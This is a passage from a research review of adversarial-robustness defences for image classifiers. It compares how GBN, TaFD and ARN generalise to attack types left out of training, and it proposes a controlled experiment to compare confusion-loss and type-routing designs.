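There is little evidence on how these defences handle attack types that were absent from training. When Liu and colleagues trained GBN without $L_2$ attacks, its accuracy under $L_2$ PGD fell from 69.5% to 41.8%. Leaving out $L_1$ attacks lowered its accuracy under $L_1$ PGD from 58.5% to 40.9%. An undefended network scored about 32% in both tests, so GBN still gave some protection. However, PGD was a weak attack here, since CW under $L_2$ reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. Xie and colleagues tested TaFD on spatial changes and on attacks that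 use an image generator, but apparently trained it on those attacks too. The results for $L_\infty$ APGD and ACE changed between their two experiments, which suggests that they retrained the networks for the new set of attacks.

No published study appears to compare the two designs. TaFD's baselines include GBN, RAMP and MNG, but no defence with an attack discriminator. Comparing scores across papers would be misleading because ARN's attacker ignored the defence, while TaFD's attacker computed gradients through it. ARN classified 61% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD, and TaFD classified 34% correctly under $L_\infty$ APGD.

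A fair comparison would train three versions of the same network on the same attacks, one with a confusion loss, one with type prediction and routing, and one with neither. It would leave out one attack at a time and test all three versions with attacks on the whole system, including attempts to reach each expert in turn. The routed version would also need a control with the same number of experts and a fixed random assignment of attacks to them, to separate the value of knowing the type from the value of extra parameters.
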